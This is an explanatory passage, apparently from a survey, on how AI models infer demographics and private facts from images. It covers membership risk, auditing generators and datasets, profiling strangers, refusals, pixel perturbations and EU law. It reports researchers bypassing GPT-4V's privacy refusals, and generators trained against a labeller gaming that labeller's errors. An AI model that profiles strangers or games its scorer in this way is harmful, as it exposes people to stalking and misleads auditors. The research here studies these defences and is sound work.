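A model can also reveal whether a particular patient's images were in its training data. This is a privacy risk because being in a hospital's training set may indicate that the person was a patient there. Askari and Golnari found that erasing demographic information didn't reduce this risk.

They took 15,000 patients from CheXpert and 15,000 from the NIH collection. For each setup, they trained 200 small classifiers on a model's embeddings, each using a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. If those 100 gave noticeably more confident correct answers about the patient than the other 100 did, an attacker could use the difference to tell whether a classifier had been trained on that patient's images.

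Patients were no easier to identify as training patients when the embeddings revealed their age, sex or race more clearly. In CheXpert, all 72 correlations between these two measures were close enough to zero for Askari and Golnari to rule out any of meaningful size. In the NIH images, six correlations for age fell outside the near-zero range, but all six were negative, so patients whose age was revealed more clearly were slightly harder to identify.

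Erasing demographic information did not lower the attacker's AUC either. For the most exposed classifiers, it was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. This experiment is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the erasure removed only information that a linear classifier could detect. A small neural network could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings almost perfectly.

The size of the classifier and the length of training mattered much more. With RAD-DINO's embeddings of CheXpert images, a small neural network trained for 30 rounds gave the attacker an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.694 for a linear classifier. The linear classifier was also slightly better at diagnosis. Training the same network for only 5 rounds also lowered the attacker's AUC to 0.694, without reducing diagnostic performance. On the NIH images, simpler or shorter training sometimes lowered diagnostic AUC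 by about 0.02.

Patients with several findings, rare findings or otherwise unusual images were the most exposed. These patients may not belong to the groups the classifier underdiagnoses, so a hospital has to check fairness and exposure separately. Using a simpler classifier also does not hide the attributes in the images. Anyone who obtains a patient's X-ray may still be able to infer the patient's sex and make a fair guess at their race, even if the image was never used for training.

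## Counting groups in image datasets and generated images

Some audits measure who appears in a set of images rather than check a decision. A developer may want to know how many of the people in a training collection are women, or whether an image generator prompted for "a person" mostly produces images of young White men. An auditor can label the images and count each group. Because no decision is involved, labelling errors can't depend on one, but they can depend on what else is in the picture.

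### From images to shares

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* describes a typical audit of image generators. The researchers wrote a prompt for a photorealistic portrait of a person, plus six versions that added an emotion such as "happy" or "fearful". Eight generators, four Western and four Chinese, produced 1,000 faces for each version, or 56,000 in total. Software located the face in each image, and the FairFace classifier labelled its gender, race and age. The researchers then compared the shares with United Nations population figures. One of their measures was

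total variation distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here pᵢ is group *i*'s share of the generated faces and qᵢ is its share of the benchmark population. The distance is the share of generated faces that would have to change group to match the benchmark. With no emotion in the prompt, 36% of the faces from the generator FLUX were female, compared with 49.7% of the world's population, so the distance was 13.7 percentage points.

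Three generators produced White faces more than 80% of the time, although the researchers estimated that White people make up about 11% of the world's population. No global statistics on race exist, so they made this rough estimate by assigning most countries' entire populations to a single group. An error of a few points would hardly matter when the gap is 70 points, but it could matter for a generator whose share of White faces was close to the estimate.

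Counting one attribute at a time can miss a shortage of people with a particular combination of attributes. FairFace labelled 97.4% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 1,000 faces as young, 17.2% as female and 13.9% as Black. If these attributes were unrelated, about 23 of the faces would show young Black women, but FairFace found six. Labelling error is an implausible explanation, because FairFace would have to misread about three quarters of the young Black women. FLUX generated 19 young Black women where 25 would be expected, a difference that chance could easily produce.

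Images that are never labelled can also distort the count. Prompts for fearful people often produced faces hidden behind hands, which the software couldn't detect, so the researchers replaced those images. Some generators also refuse certain requests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the study's requests, and for 44% of those about race.

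Generated people have no self-reported identity, so their labels can only be based on appearance. If an audit finds that 9% of a generator's faces are Black, this means that the labeller classed 9% of them as Black from how they looked.

### The people in LAION-400M

In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues released an analysis of the people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Their copy held 376 million images because some were no longer online. A detector drew boxes around 277 million people, and removing very small boxes left 200 million. On two collections with hand-checked boxes, the detector found 98% and 95% of the people, with no consistent difference by gender, race or skin tone.

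The researchers labelled gender with the classifier described earlier, which was trained on the answers of three conversational models. For race, they searched the captions for country names and other terms linked to seven groups, and sampled a million people per group. The same three models labelled each person, and the researchers kept a person only if all three gave the same label and it matched the caption. About 335,000 of the million Black candidates passed, but only 26,809 of the million Latino candidates did. The researchers then trained a second classifier on a balanced selection of the people who passed, plus some whose race all three models labelled unclear.

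This classifier was right for 87% of the images held back from training, and for 91% of the Latino ones. The models Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested did far worse on Latino faces. But the held-back Latino images came from the 2.7% of candidates on whom the models and the caption had all agreed, which had already excluded the people who are hard to classify. The test also measures agreement with the models and captions rather than with human labels, which the researchers did use to check their gender labels.

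In the whole dataset, the classifiers labelled 42% of the people male, 35% female, and the rest mixed or unclear. They labelled 28% White, about four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear race label. In the test, the classifier put White people in the "unclear" category more often than people in other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues think the true White share is higher than 28%.

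The counts for the smallest groups are the least certain. If the classifier labelled 1% of the 56 million White people as Southeast Asian, it would add 560,000 people to a group that makes up a small fraction of the dataset.

### Crime-related captions

Girrbach and colleagues collected all the images whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" or "suspect". They then calculated how each group's share changed:

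relative change = (share among images with crime words ÷ share in the whole dataset) − 1

| Group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a suspect. The list also includes "battery", which appears in captions about phones.

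As with a fairness gap, labelling errors unrelated to the captions would usually shrink these changes, while errors related to the captions could exaggerate them. For example, the classifier might label a hooded figure in a stock photograph of a hacker as male. Such errors can't explain much of the result for men. If men were half the people in the dataset, a 57% increase would make them 78.5% of those in the crime-related images. For errors alone to produce that share, the classifier would have to label more than half the women in those images as male.

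The result for Middle Eastern people is less certain. Suppose they make up 2% of the people with a race label and therefore 6% of those in the crime-related images. The classifier could produce this whole increase by mislabelling about 4% of everyone else in the crime-related images as Middle Eastern, if it rarely made that mistake elsewhere. It learned the category partly from captions that named countries such as Iraq and Syria. If many of the images with those captions were news photographs, the classifier might label someone Middle Eastern because of a uniform or a ruined street. Labelling a few hundred of the crime-related images by hand would show whether this happens. The increase for Black people is more certain, because models recognise Black faces much more reliably.

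The same concern applies to the topics that Girrbach and colleagues linked to each group using machine-written descriptions of the people. Cricket was among the strongest topics for South Asian men, weapons for Middle Eastern men and ageing for White men. The researchers say that regional topics are to be expected because they used regions to train the labeller. If the labeller has learned to treat a cricket bat as a sign that a player is South Asian, it produced part of the association between cricket and South Asian men.

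Captions of men were negative in tone more often than captions of women (33% against 21%), and captions of Middle Eastern people were negative most often (40%). But detection software gave higher hate speech scores to captions of women than to captions of men, and many of the high scores were for sexual content.

### From the dataset to the models

A model trained on these images could learn their associations. To test this, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each one, they found the captions that contained the word and calculated the share of women among the images that showed only women or only men. They compared this share with the gender bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. A model's bias for category *c* was

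d(c) = (average similarity of *c* to images of women − average similarity of *c* to images of men) ÷ (standard deviation of the similarities)

They also used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make images of each category, aiming for 100 usable ones, and calculated the share of women. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the researchers expected to be similar.

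They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the share of women in the dataset. R², the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for, was 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which images of women and men they used, and 0.63 and 0.64 for the two generators. From this, they conclude that 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias can be linearly explained by how often gender and category occur together in the data.

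This result doesn't show that balancing the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. Suppose that, for every category, a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than they appeared in the dataset. R² would be 1 because the fitted line would account for the constant difference, even though the generator had made the imbalance worse. The result is also a correlation, so showing that the data cause the bias would require training a model on rebalanced data, which the researchers suggest as future work for race. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few captions linked the categories to people who weren't White.

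Some labelling errors would leave R² unchanged. If the classifier misread 5% of women and 3% of men in every category, the measured share of women would be

0.95 × true share + 0.03 × (1 − true share) = 0.03 + 0.92 × true share

This is a straight-line function of the true share, so the fit would be just as good. Errors that vary between categories are more serious. For example, if the classifier labels women in hard hats as male, it will undercount women among builders in the dataset. InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that helped train the classifier, also labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's images. If it makes the same mistake, the dataset and the generated images will seem more similar than they are.

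The CLIP result depends less on shared errors. The fit was best, at 0.71, with LAION-400M images labelled by the conversational models, but it was still at least 0.57 with images from two other sources, one of which had human gender labels. Shared errors may therefore have strengthened the relationship but are unlikely to have created it.

### Comparing labellers with people

Before auditing eight generators, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested FairFace on the Chicago Face Database, which contains photographs of real people with recorded gender and race. FairFace classified gender correctly for 97% of faces and race correctly for 90%, using four racial groups. The study's 19 human raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, so for these groups FairFace may be close to the best accuracy possible from a photograph.

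Models agree less with people about attributes that are hard to see. Dai and colleagues had 12 people and two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rate 300 generated images from 0 to 5 for how strongly each showed a particular stereotype. For stereotypes about race, gender, profession and age, both models' scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.84. For the rest, which included religion, nationality and disability, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.60. These ratings measure stereotypes rather than group labels, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling.

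In some of the disagreements, the models seem to have rated the surroundings instead of the person. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated it 0.4 on average for the stereotype that hunters are men, but both models rated it 4.

The count also depends on how readily the labeller abstains. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether images from the generator Qwen-Image showed the stereotypical attribute, its opposite or neither. The prompts for these images had not specified either attribute. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the images and its opposite in 5.4%. GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often, finding the stereotype in 37.0% and its opposite in 3.5%. Both models found the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages. The researchers had kept only prompts that tended to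 produce a stereotype, so the percentages don't apply to generated images in general.

Models can also score edited portraits more generously than people do. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, had three image editors change 84 FairFace portraits, for example by showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. Two vision-language models scored the results, and three people scored each result in a sample of 500. The table shows the average scores for that sample. Edit success is scored from 1 to 5. For skin tone, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin.

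| Editor | Edit success, models | Edit success, people | Skin tone, models | Skin tone, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

The models rated FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit about equally, while people clearly preferred Qwen-Edit. The models' ratings also indicated about three times as much skin lightening as people's ratings did. Models and people gave similar scores for unintended changes of race.

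Across all 5,040 edited portraits, the models rated skin as lighter in 72% to 75% of edits of Black and Indian people, compared with 44% of edits of White people. The human scores also differed by race, which supports the finding that editors treat the groups differently. But the percentages are probably too high, and each group's figure is based on only 12 original portraits.

### Using the prompt as the reference label

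Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers often prompt an image generator for, for example, a Black woman and check whether the labelling model assigns that race and gender. CLIP and FairFace labelled race with 95% to 96% accuracy in such a test in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, whereas FairFace scored 90% on the photographs of real people.

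The test over-represents faces that fit a stereotype. A generator asked for an Asian woman will tend to draw the features most strongly associated with those words in web images, and the labeller may have learned from similar images. A prompt for "a person" names no race, so it may produce more ambiguous faces. Audits mostly use such prompts, so the labeller could make more errors in the audit than in the test.

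Generated images also don't always match their prompts. In scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, Dai and colleagues found that it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the cases where the opposite was requested. When asked for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man in every image they sampled. A labeller that correctly identified these men as male would be scored as wrong in a test that used the prompt as the correct label.

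### Training a generator to satisfy a labeller

Some developers also train generators to increase diversity. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images, a labeller scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. The labeller's mistakes therefore affect what the generator learns to produce.

Suppose a developer uses rewards to train an image generator until CLIP labels 20% of its faces Latino. CLIP often mistakes White faces for Latino ones, so the generator could reach the target by producing the kind of White face that CLIP mislabels. Measured diversity would then rise even if people saw none of the faces as Latino. The developer could not detect or correct this using error rates from ordinary photographs, because training favours the images that CLIP mislabels.

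Onoda and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to make generated people more diverse, compared the labels that CLIP, FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL assigned to the same portraits. An increase in diversity is suspect if it appears in only one model's labels. This check works better for White, Black and Asian faces than for Indian and Latino faces, on which the three models rarely agreed.

The same problem can arise without any training. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes by having Qwen3-VL rewrite the prompts or by shifting the prompt's embedding away from the stereotype. Qwen3-VL also scored the images. An image that matched the original prompt scored 100 × (1 − b ÷ 5), where b is its stereotype rating from 0 to 5, and any other image scored 0. On a subset of 297 prompts, three of the four methods they rechecked raised the average score by 6 to 14 points. When a separate model,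 InternVL3, rated the stereotypes, none of the methods clearly improved the score.

This doesn't prove that the improvement was an artefact. InternVL3 also gave lower stereotype ratings after every method. Its ratings correlated less closely with human ratings than Qwen3-VL's did (0.46 against 0.76), and it rated the original images as only mildly stereotyped, which left less room for improvement. Human ratings would settle the question better, but even they might not be enough for a generator trained to draw more Latino or Indian people, since human raters often confused these groups too.

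## Inferring private facts about individuals, and attempts to prevent it

An auditor needs only group totals, but someone else could use the same model to find out where a particular stranger lives, how old they are or what they earn. A photograph of the stranger's kitchen may reveal enough, even if the stranger isn't in it.

### From objects to personal facts

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a student's room. GPT-4V recognised the logo on the wall as that of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin football team, and inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin.

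The model first identifies objects, writing and places in the image, then applies general knowledge, such as that Green Bay Packers fans often live in Wisconsin. Local brands in a kitchen can also suggest a person's country, and a university emblem can suggest their education. These inferences are only probable, since the Packers also have fans in other states. A face classifier like FairFace can't make them, because it needs a face and returns only the labels it learned in training.

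Enlarging small details can help a model infer where a photograph was taken. In a photograph of a kitchen, GPT-4V picked out a document that was too small to read but looked informative. After software enlarged that part of the image, the model identified the document as a Colorado tax form. When Tömekçe and colleagues automated this step, the share of homes that GPT-4V placed in the right city or state rose from 58% to 65%.

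### The first systematic test

Tömekçe and colleagues collected images from Reddit, where most people post under pseudonyms. They labelled the images by hand for eight attributes of the person who posted them, using only the image and web searches. They then read each person's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels. Fewer than 10% of these labels came from images that showed any part of the person, such as a hand or a reflection.

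Of the seven models tested, GPT-4V did best, with 77.6% of its answers correct (95% confidence interval 74% to 81%). The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, scored 66.4%. The table shows GPT-4V's results.

| Attribute | Labels | Correct (%) | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5 | Same category |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0 | Right country, or more precise |
| Place of the photograph | 92 | 79.3 | Right country, or more precise |
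| Education | 36 | 77.8 | Same category |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4 | Same or a very similar job |
| Age | 82 | 74.4 | Age ranges overlap by more than half |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2 | Has a partner or not |
| Income | 82 | 46.3 | Same category |

The researchers chose forums likely to contain revealing pictures and recorded an attribute only when they could infer it reliably from the image. The score therefore measures how often GPT-4V found a fact that a careful person had also found. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary photographs that reveal such facts, which could be far lower than in this sample.

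The labels may also contain mistakes that the comments didn't expose. If a poster never mentioned their sex, the researchers' guess stayed in the dataset. Suppose the researchers and GPT-4V both inferred from a shelf of cosmetics that the poster was a woman. The test would count GPT-4V's answer as correct even if the poster was a man and the cosmetics were his girlfriend's.

Labelling the dataset took the researchers about 40 hours and cost $1,400, by their estimate, while GPT-4V processed it in 5 minutes for $12, making it 480 times faster. This comparison favours the model, because the researchers had to work out which attributes each image revealed, while the model was asked only about those attributes. But even if the true advantage were a tenth as large, it would remove a practical barrier to profiling strangers. Hardly anyone would pay an investigator to study a random person's holiday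 pictures, but a model could process thousands of accounts for very little money.

### Videos and a comparison with people

People can also guess a good deal about strangers, so a model's accuracy is more informative when compared with human accuracy. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. The study asked several models to infer seven attributes of each video's creator, and had 60 other people each guess the same attributes for ten videos. Four fifths of the videos showed someone, so guesses could draw on both appearance and surroundings.

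The researchers conclude that the models are "superhuman" at this task. However, the accuracy figures leave out "unknown" answers, which the models gave often and people gave only for location. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max on the full videos. The last two columns count "unknown" as a miss.

| Attribute | Model's accuracy when it answered (%) | Videos it answered (%) | Model correct, all videos (%) | People correct, all judgements (%) |
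|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79 | 74 | 59 | 67 |
| Age band | 50 | 81 | 40 | 56 |
| Education | 36 | 71 | 25 | 38 |
| Marital status | 67 | 37 | 24 | 48 |
| Income band | 18 | 74 | 14 | 23 |
| Location | 37 | 74 | 28 | 21 |
| Occupation | 35 | 76 | 27 | 30 |

Counted this way, people did better on everything except location. When the model did estimate income, its accuracy was barely above the 17% expected from random guessing among the six bands. The comparison is still imperfect, because 600 human judgements at six per video cover only about 100 of the 508 videos.

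Which measure matters depends on the user's goal. A model that returns "unknown" doesn't help a stalker interested in one woman, but a fraudster looking for easy targets among a million accounts can ignore the unknowns. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the more worrying model for fraud. Given 15 frames from each video, it named an occupation for 43% of the videos and chose correctly among 22 options 68% of the time.

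The researchers also asked models which objects had led to each answer, then blurred those objects and asked again. For gender, the objects the models named tended to affect the answer, but for some other attributes the link was weak. Models often cited mobile phones as evidence, although phones tended to mislead them. Users who rely on a model's explanation to decide what to hide in an image may therefore hide the wrong thing.

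### Facts spread over several images

Photographs of a face, a prescription and a train ticket may each reveal little alone, but they reveal more once someone works out that they belong to the same person. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of linking with 40 fictional people, each with ten images and a written description. Some questions asked whether two images concerned the same person. Others required several steps, such as linking a face to a place and then that place to a name.

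They evaluated more than 50 models but ran the linking tests only on those that could handle several images. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model, had the highest average score, at 87%. A version with an eighth as many parameters also scored 87%, so the ability doesn't require a very large model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83%. GPT-5 scored only 46%, mainly because it refused to answer many questions.

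These profiles are easier to piece together than most real ones, because the researchers built in reliable links between the images. A real person's photographs also contain other people's belongings, borrowed cars and hotel rooms. The benchmark shows that the models can connect the clues, but it does not measure how often real accounts contain enough of them.

### Scoring a combination of clues

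Facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Suppose an anonymous poster lives in a city of 400,000 people. Knowing that she is a woman leaves about 200,000 candidates. If an eighth of them are in their thirties, knowing her age band leaves 25,000. If one in 50 of those is a nurse, knowing her job leaves 500. The view from her window might narrow the search to one street.

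Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite an earlier finding that postal code, date of birth and gender together identify 87% of Americans. They propose a privacy score that takes such combinations into account, and divide attributes into four levels:

- Level 1 identifies a person directly, like a recognisable face or a passport number.
- Level 2 is sensitive or refers to a person, like a medical condition or a full name.
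- Level 3 helps to identify someone in combination, like age, gender or occupation.
- Level 4 is usually harmless, like the inside of a home.

If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of attributes an image reveals at each level, then

weighted sum = 330c₁ + 30c₂ + 5c₃ + c₄

A further calculation converts the sum into a score from 0 to 1. The weights make one attribute at a higher level outweigh any combination from the levels below. This conflicts with the purpose of the score. A postal code, date of birth and gender together identify most Americans, yet an image that reveals all three ranks as a smaller risk (15 points) than one that reveals only an unidentified person's illness (30 points).

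Tsaprazlis and colleagues used the framework to test how well models judge the privacy risk of 6,736 images. With no explanation of the risk levels, Gemini 3 Flash assigned the right level to 40% of the images and GPT-5.2 to 32%. Both rated the risk too low on average, especially when it came from a combination of clues. Explaining the levels raised these shares to 70% and 63%. In a separate test, the researchers told Gemini to assume that all faces were hidden, and it often rated photographs from medical settings as almost risk-free.

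GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash produced the reference labels, so Gemini 3 Flash was partly scored against its own labels. People who checked 65 images agreed with one another on 87% of the labels, with GPT-5.1 on 82%, and with Gemini on 75%. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but a model might well give too reassuring an answer to someone who asks whether a picture is safe to post.

### Location

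A single street photograph can reveal where it was taken. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of 500 dashboard-camera images from European cities within half a kilometre of the right spot. The success rate depends heavily on the images. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 41.6% on the same set but 14.5% on 200 street images from around the world. The campaign group Privacy International points out in *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) that removing the GPS data from a photograph's file doesn't prevent this. It lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the risks.

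### Correct guesses, wrong guesses and harm

A correct guess can lead a stalker to the nurse's street. But if the model got her age band wrong, she would not be among the 500 candidates, and the stalker might mistake another nurse for her.

Errors also accumulate when a profile contains several guesses. If a model is right about each of three facts 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right for only 51% of people. A fluent explanation can make the profiles with errors look just as convincing as the correct ones.

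Some guesses depend on stereotypes. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' video study, a model inferred that a creator was female partly because the slow shots of stone railings and reflections in water seemed typical of women. It inferred that she was single because nobody else appeared. Such reasoning may often give the right answer, but it will be wrong about men who film similar scenes and married people who walk alone.

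The benchmarks measure accuracy, which captures only part of the harm. MultiPriv gives a wrong answer the same score as a refusal, so a model can look safer because it is often wrong. But a wrong answer can harm the person concerned in ways that a refusal would not. For example, a landlord may turn down an applicant because of a wrong estimate of their income.

### What users think

In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about models analysing their social media videos, and the interviewees raised fears of both kinds of harm. Eight feared that strangers could identify them and then dox or harass them. One was "dumbfounded" when a model named their street from a photograph of a pigeon. Another worried that a video filmed at Malaysia's Batu Caves would get them wrongly classed as a local Indian Buddhist.

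Seven participants edited their pictures or videos, for example by blurring road signs, and ten limited what they filmed or posted. Four doubted that such measures worked against advanced AI. One thought it was easy enough to hide a sign in a picture, but too much work to find everything revealing in a video several minutes long. Another thought a model's mistakes could be helpful, because a wrong location had protected their privacy.

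Ten of the 17 participants wanted platforms to detect revealing details automatically. Eleven participants were students, so this result is weak evidence of how common the view is among all users.

### How often models refuse

Developers train some models to refuse requests that invade privacy, and may also filter the requests. Refusal rates vary widely. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked plain questions, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of them. In the linking tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused about 45% and Qwen3-VL about 1%.

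Refusal rates also depend on the model's reasoning setting and the language of the question, which have little to do with the risk. GPT-5 refused 30% of the linking questions when set to reason briefly and 68% when set to reason at length. At the medium reasoning setting, it refused 56% of the questions in Chinese and 43% in English. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 28% in Chinese and 8% in English.

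A model that refuses a question may still be able to work out the answer. GPT-5 was right on 91% of the linking questions it answered, far above its overall score of 46%, though the 91% could overstate its ability if it tended to refuse the harder questions.

Users can also bypass refusals. Tömekçe and colleagues reduced GPT-4V's refusal rate to zero, and its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 77.6%. They informed OpenAI and Google before publishing. GPT-4V is an old model, and its successors' refusals may be harder to bypass. But someone with bad intentions can choose an open model that rarely refuses, so stricter refusals in commercial products would mainly stop casual misuse.

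### How refusals obstruct fairness audits

A model that refuses to tell a stalker someone's race will usually also refuse an auditor who needs the answer only for a group average, because both ask the same question. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) asked three open models direct questions about people's age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. LLaVA-1.5 refused 3% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL 9% and InternVL3 54%. An auditor who used InternVL3 to label images could lose half the sample.

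Refusals that depend on the photograph can also bias the result. Suppose the identity-check company has 200 Latino customers, and its classifier accepts 160 of them (80%). Faces are harder to see in the rejected customers' photographs, so the labeller refuses to label 30 of those 40 customers, compared with 40 of the 160 accepted ones. That leaves 130 labelled customers, 120 of them accepted, so the audit would measure an acceptance rate of 92%.

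The company can check for this problem without knowing anyone's race by comparing how often the labeller refuses to label accepted and rejected photographs. If the rates differ, it could instead use CLIP or a small trained classifier, which cannot refuse. But these may be less accurate for some groups, so refusals could lead auditors to use worse labels.

### Changes too small to see

Since refusals are unreliable, some researchers try to protect the photograph itself. One approach alters its pixels in ways that people barely notice but that change how a model responds.

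Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, look for changes that make a model refuse private questions while still answering ordinary ones. Their method adjusts the image in many small steps to minimise

0.6 × (−log P(refusal | private question)) + 0.4 × log P(refusal | ordinary question)

P is the probability the model gives to a refusal, and the method averages each term over several questions. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse private questions, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to refuse ordinary ones. Each colour value may change by at most 6 on a scale from 0 to 255.

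Three older open models answered 77% to 94% of the private questions about the original images. After the changes, they answered 14% to 25% of the private questions and still answered 89% to 95% of the ordinary ones. Two of the models answered about a third of the private questions that the method had not used while adjusting the image. These figures count any reply as an answer, right or wrong. The protection largely failed when Fan and colleagues showed the images to a model other than the one they had designed the changes for.

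PrivMark instead targets the model's internal representation. Xing and colleagues collected pairs of responses that differ in whether they reveal personal attributes. "A person sitting on a park bench" might be paired with a version that mentions the person's age and race. They recorded the model's internal activations for each response and averaged the differences:

**v** = average of (**h** for the private response − **h** for the revealing response)

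The method then searches for a small pixel change that shifts the model's activations in the direction of **v**. Leaving attributes out of a description turned out to need a different direction from refusing a direct question, so the method calculates both.

The method's best result was an 86% drop in words revealing these attributes in InternVL3's descriptions, but that version targeted only descriptions. When one image was used both to reduce revealing words in Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions and to make the model refuse direct questions, revealing words fell by 59% and the model refused 44% of the questions. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions also fell, from 63% to 40%. Blind people who rely on a model to describe pictures would be among those affected by this loss of accuracy.

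The effect on commercial models was weaker. When images were protected against Qwen2.5-VL, revealing words fell by 26% in GPT-4o's descriptions, 35% in Claude Sonnet 3.7's and 6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Random noise of the same strength reduced them by 13% for GPT-4o, 21% for Claude and not at all for Gemini. Xing and colleagues warn that their measurements don't justify describing PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee, and that an attacker who knew about the changes to the images might be able to counter them.

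Someone who posts a photograph can't know which model a stranger will use on it, and can't update copies that others have already saved. Changes to the photograph that prevent inference today may therefore fail on next year's models.

### Removing telling details

Jin and colleagues' tool, VeilLens, removes the clues themselves from an image. The user first chooses how much to reveal, for example their city but not their street. A vision-language model (GPT-5 by default) lists the details that would reveal more, and other software finds each one in the image. The user accepts or rejects each proposed edit, and an image generator redraws the selected areas. The vision-language model then checks the edited image for remaining clues and can start another round.

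On 500 images, VeilLens lowered the average privacy risk score from 0.314 to 0.161, a fall of 48.7%. GPT-5.2 estimated the scores before and after editing, using the four-level framework. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates fell by 47.7%, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But models tend to underestimate this kind of risk, and the test didn't measure whether anyone could still identify the people in the edited images.

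The location test is stronger evidence because it compares guesses with known coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of the original street images within half a kilometre of their true location, but only 14.6% after VeilLens edited them. It still placed 36.4% of the edited images within 10 kilometres. Asking OpenAI's image editor GPT-Image-2 to remove the clues in one go worked nearly as well, leaving 17.4% within half a kilometre, but it changed almost every pixel, while VeilLens changed about a fifth.

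In a test on 100 images, repeated rounds of checking and editing reduced the share that a model could place within a kilometre from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three. Models don't reliably identify which details matter, and repetition partly makes up for this because each round examines the whole image again. The later rounds sometimes had to redraw whole building fronts or road layouts.

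The 25 participants in one study preferred the protected image in 106 of 150 choices, and 13 of them rated their willingness to use the prototype at least 6 out of 7. Participants had seen an explanation of what each original revealed, which probably made the protected versions more appealing.

Sometimes the detail that reveals private information is also the reason for sharing the picture. VeilLens anonymised two people's faces to hide their relationship, which would spoil most pictures of friends. The areas it redraws also contain invented scenery, so the photograph is no longer a reliable record of the place.

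With its default model, VeilLens sends the original photograph to OpenAI, a disclosure some users want to avoid. Jin and colleagues suggest running a model on hardware the user controls instead. VeilLens also checks each image separately, so two photographs that both pass could still identify someone when viewed together.

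## What European and United States law allows

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview, and wants to know whether it rejects Black applicants more often than White ones. The applicants sent photographs but did not state their race, so the employer plans to label the photographs by race with a vision-language model and compare the groups' invitation rates. In the European Union, this plan has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. In the United States, the rules depend largely on the state.

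### The EU ban on inferring race from faces

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use biometric data to sort people individually by race, politics, union membership, religion, philosophical belief, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban has applied since February 2025, and Pingen (2025) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover. Sex and age are not on the list, so the ban would not stop the employer from labelling applicants by sex or estimating their ages.

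The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The employer's plan seems to meet all five conditions: it uses an AI system, the system categorises people by biometric data, it categorises them individually, it relies on their faces, and its purpose is to infer their race.

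Even if the employer wants only group totals, the guidelines list "attribute estimation", meaning demographic counts based on features such as face or skin colour, among their examples of individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the same practice as group-level analysis outside the ban, which contradicts the guidelines' wording. A vision-language model also labels each photograph before anyone adds up the totals.

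According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that sort people by skin colour, so the employer could compare skin types instead of races if it found a labeller that could tell skin types apart. Sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as a headscarf or a cross, does not count as biometric categorisation. A vision-language model uses the face and the clothes together, so it is hard to tell whether a label it produces counts.

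### The exception for labelling datasets

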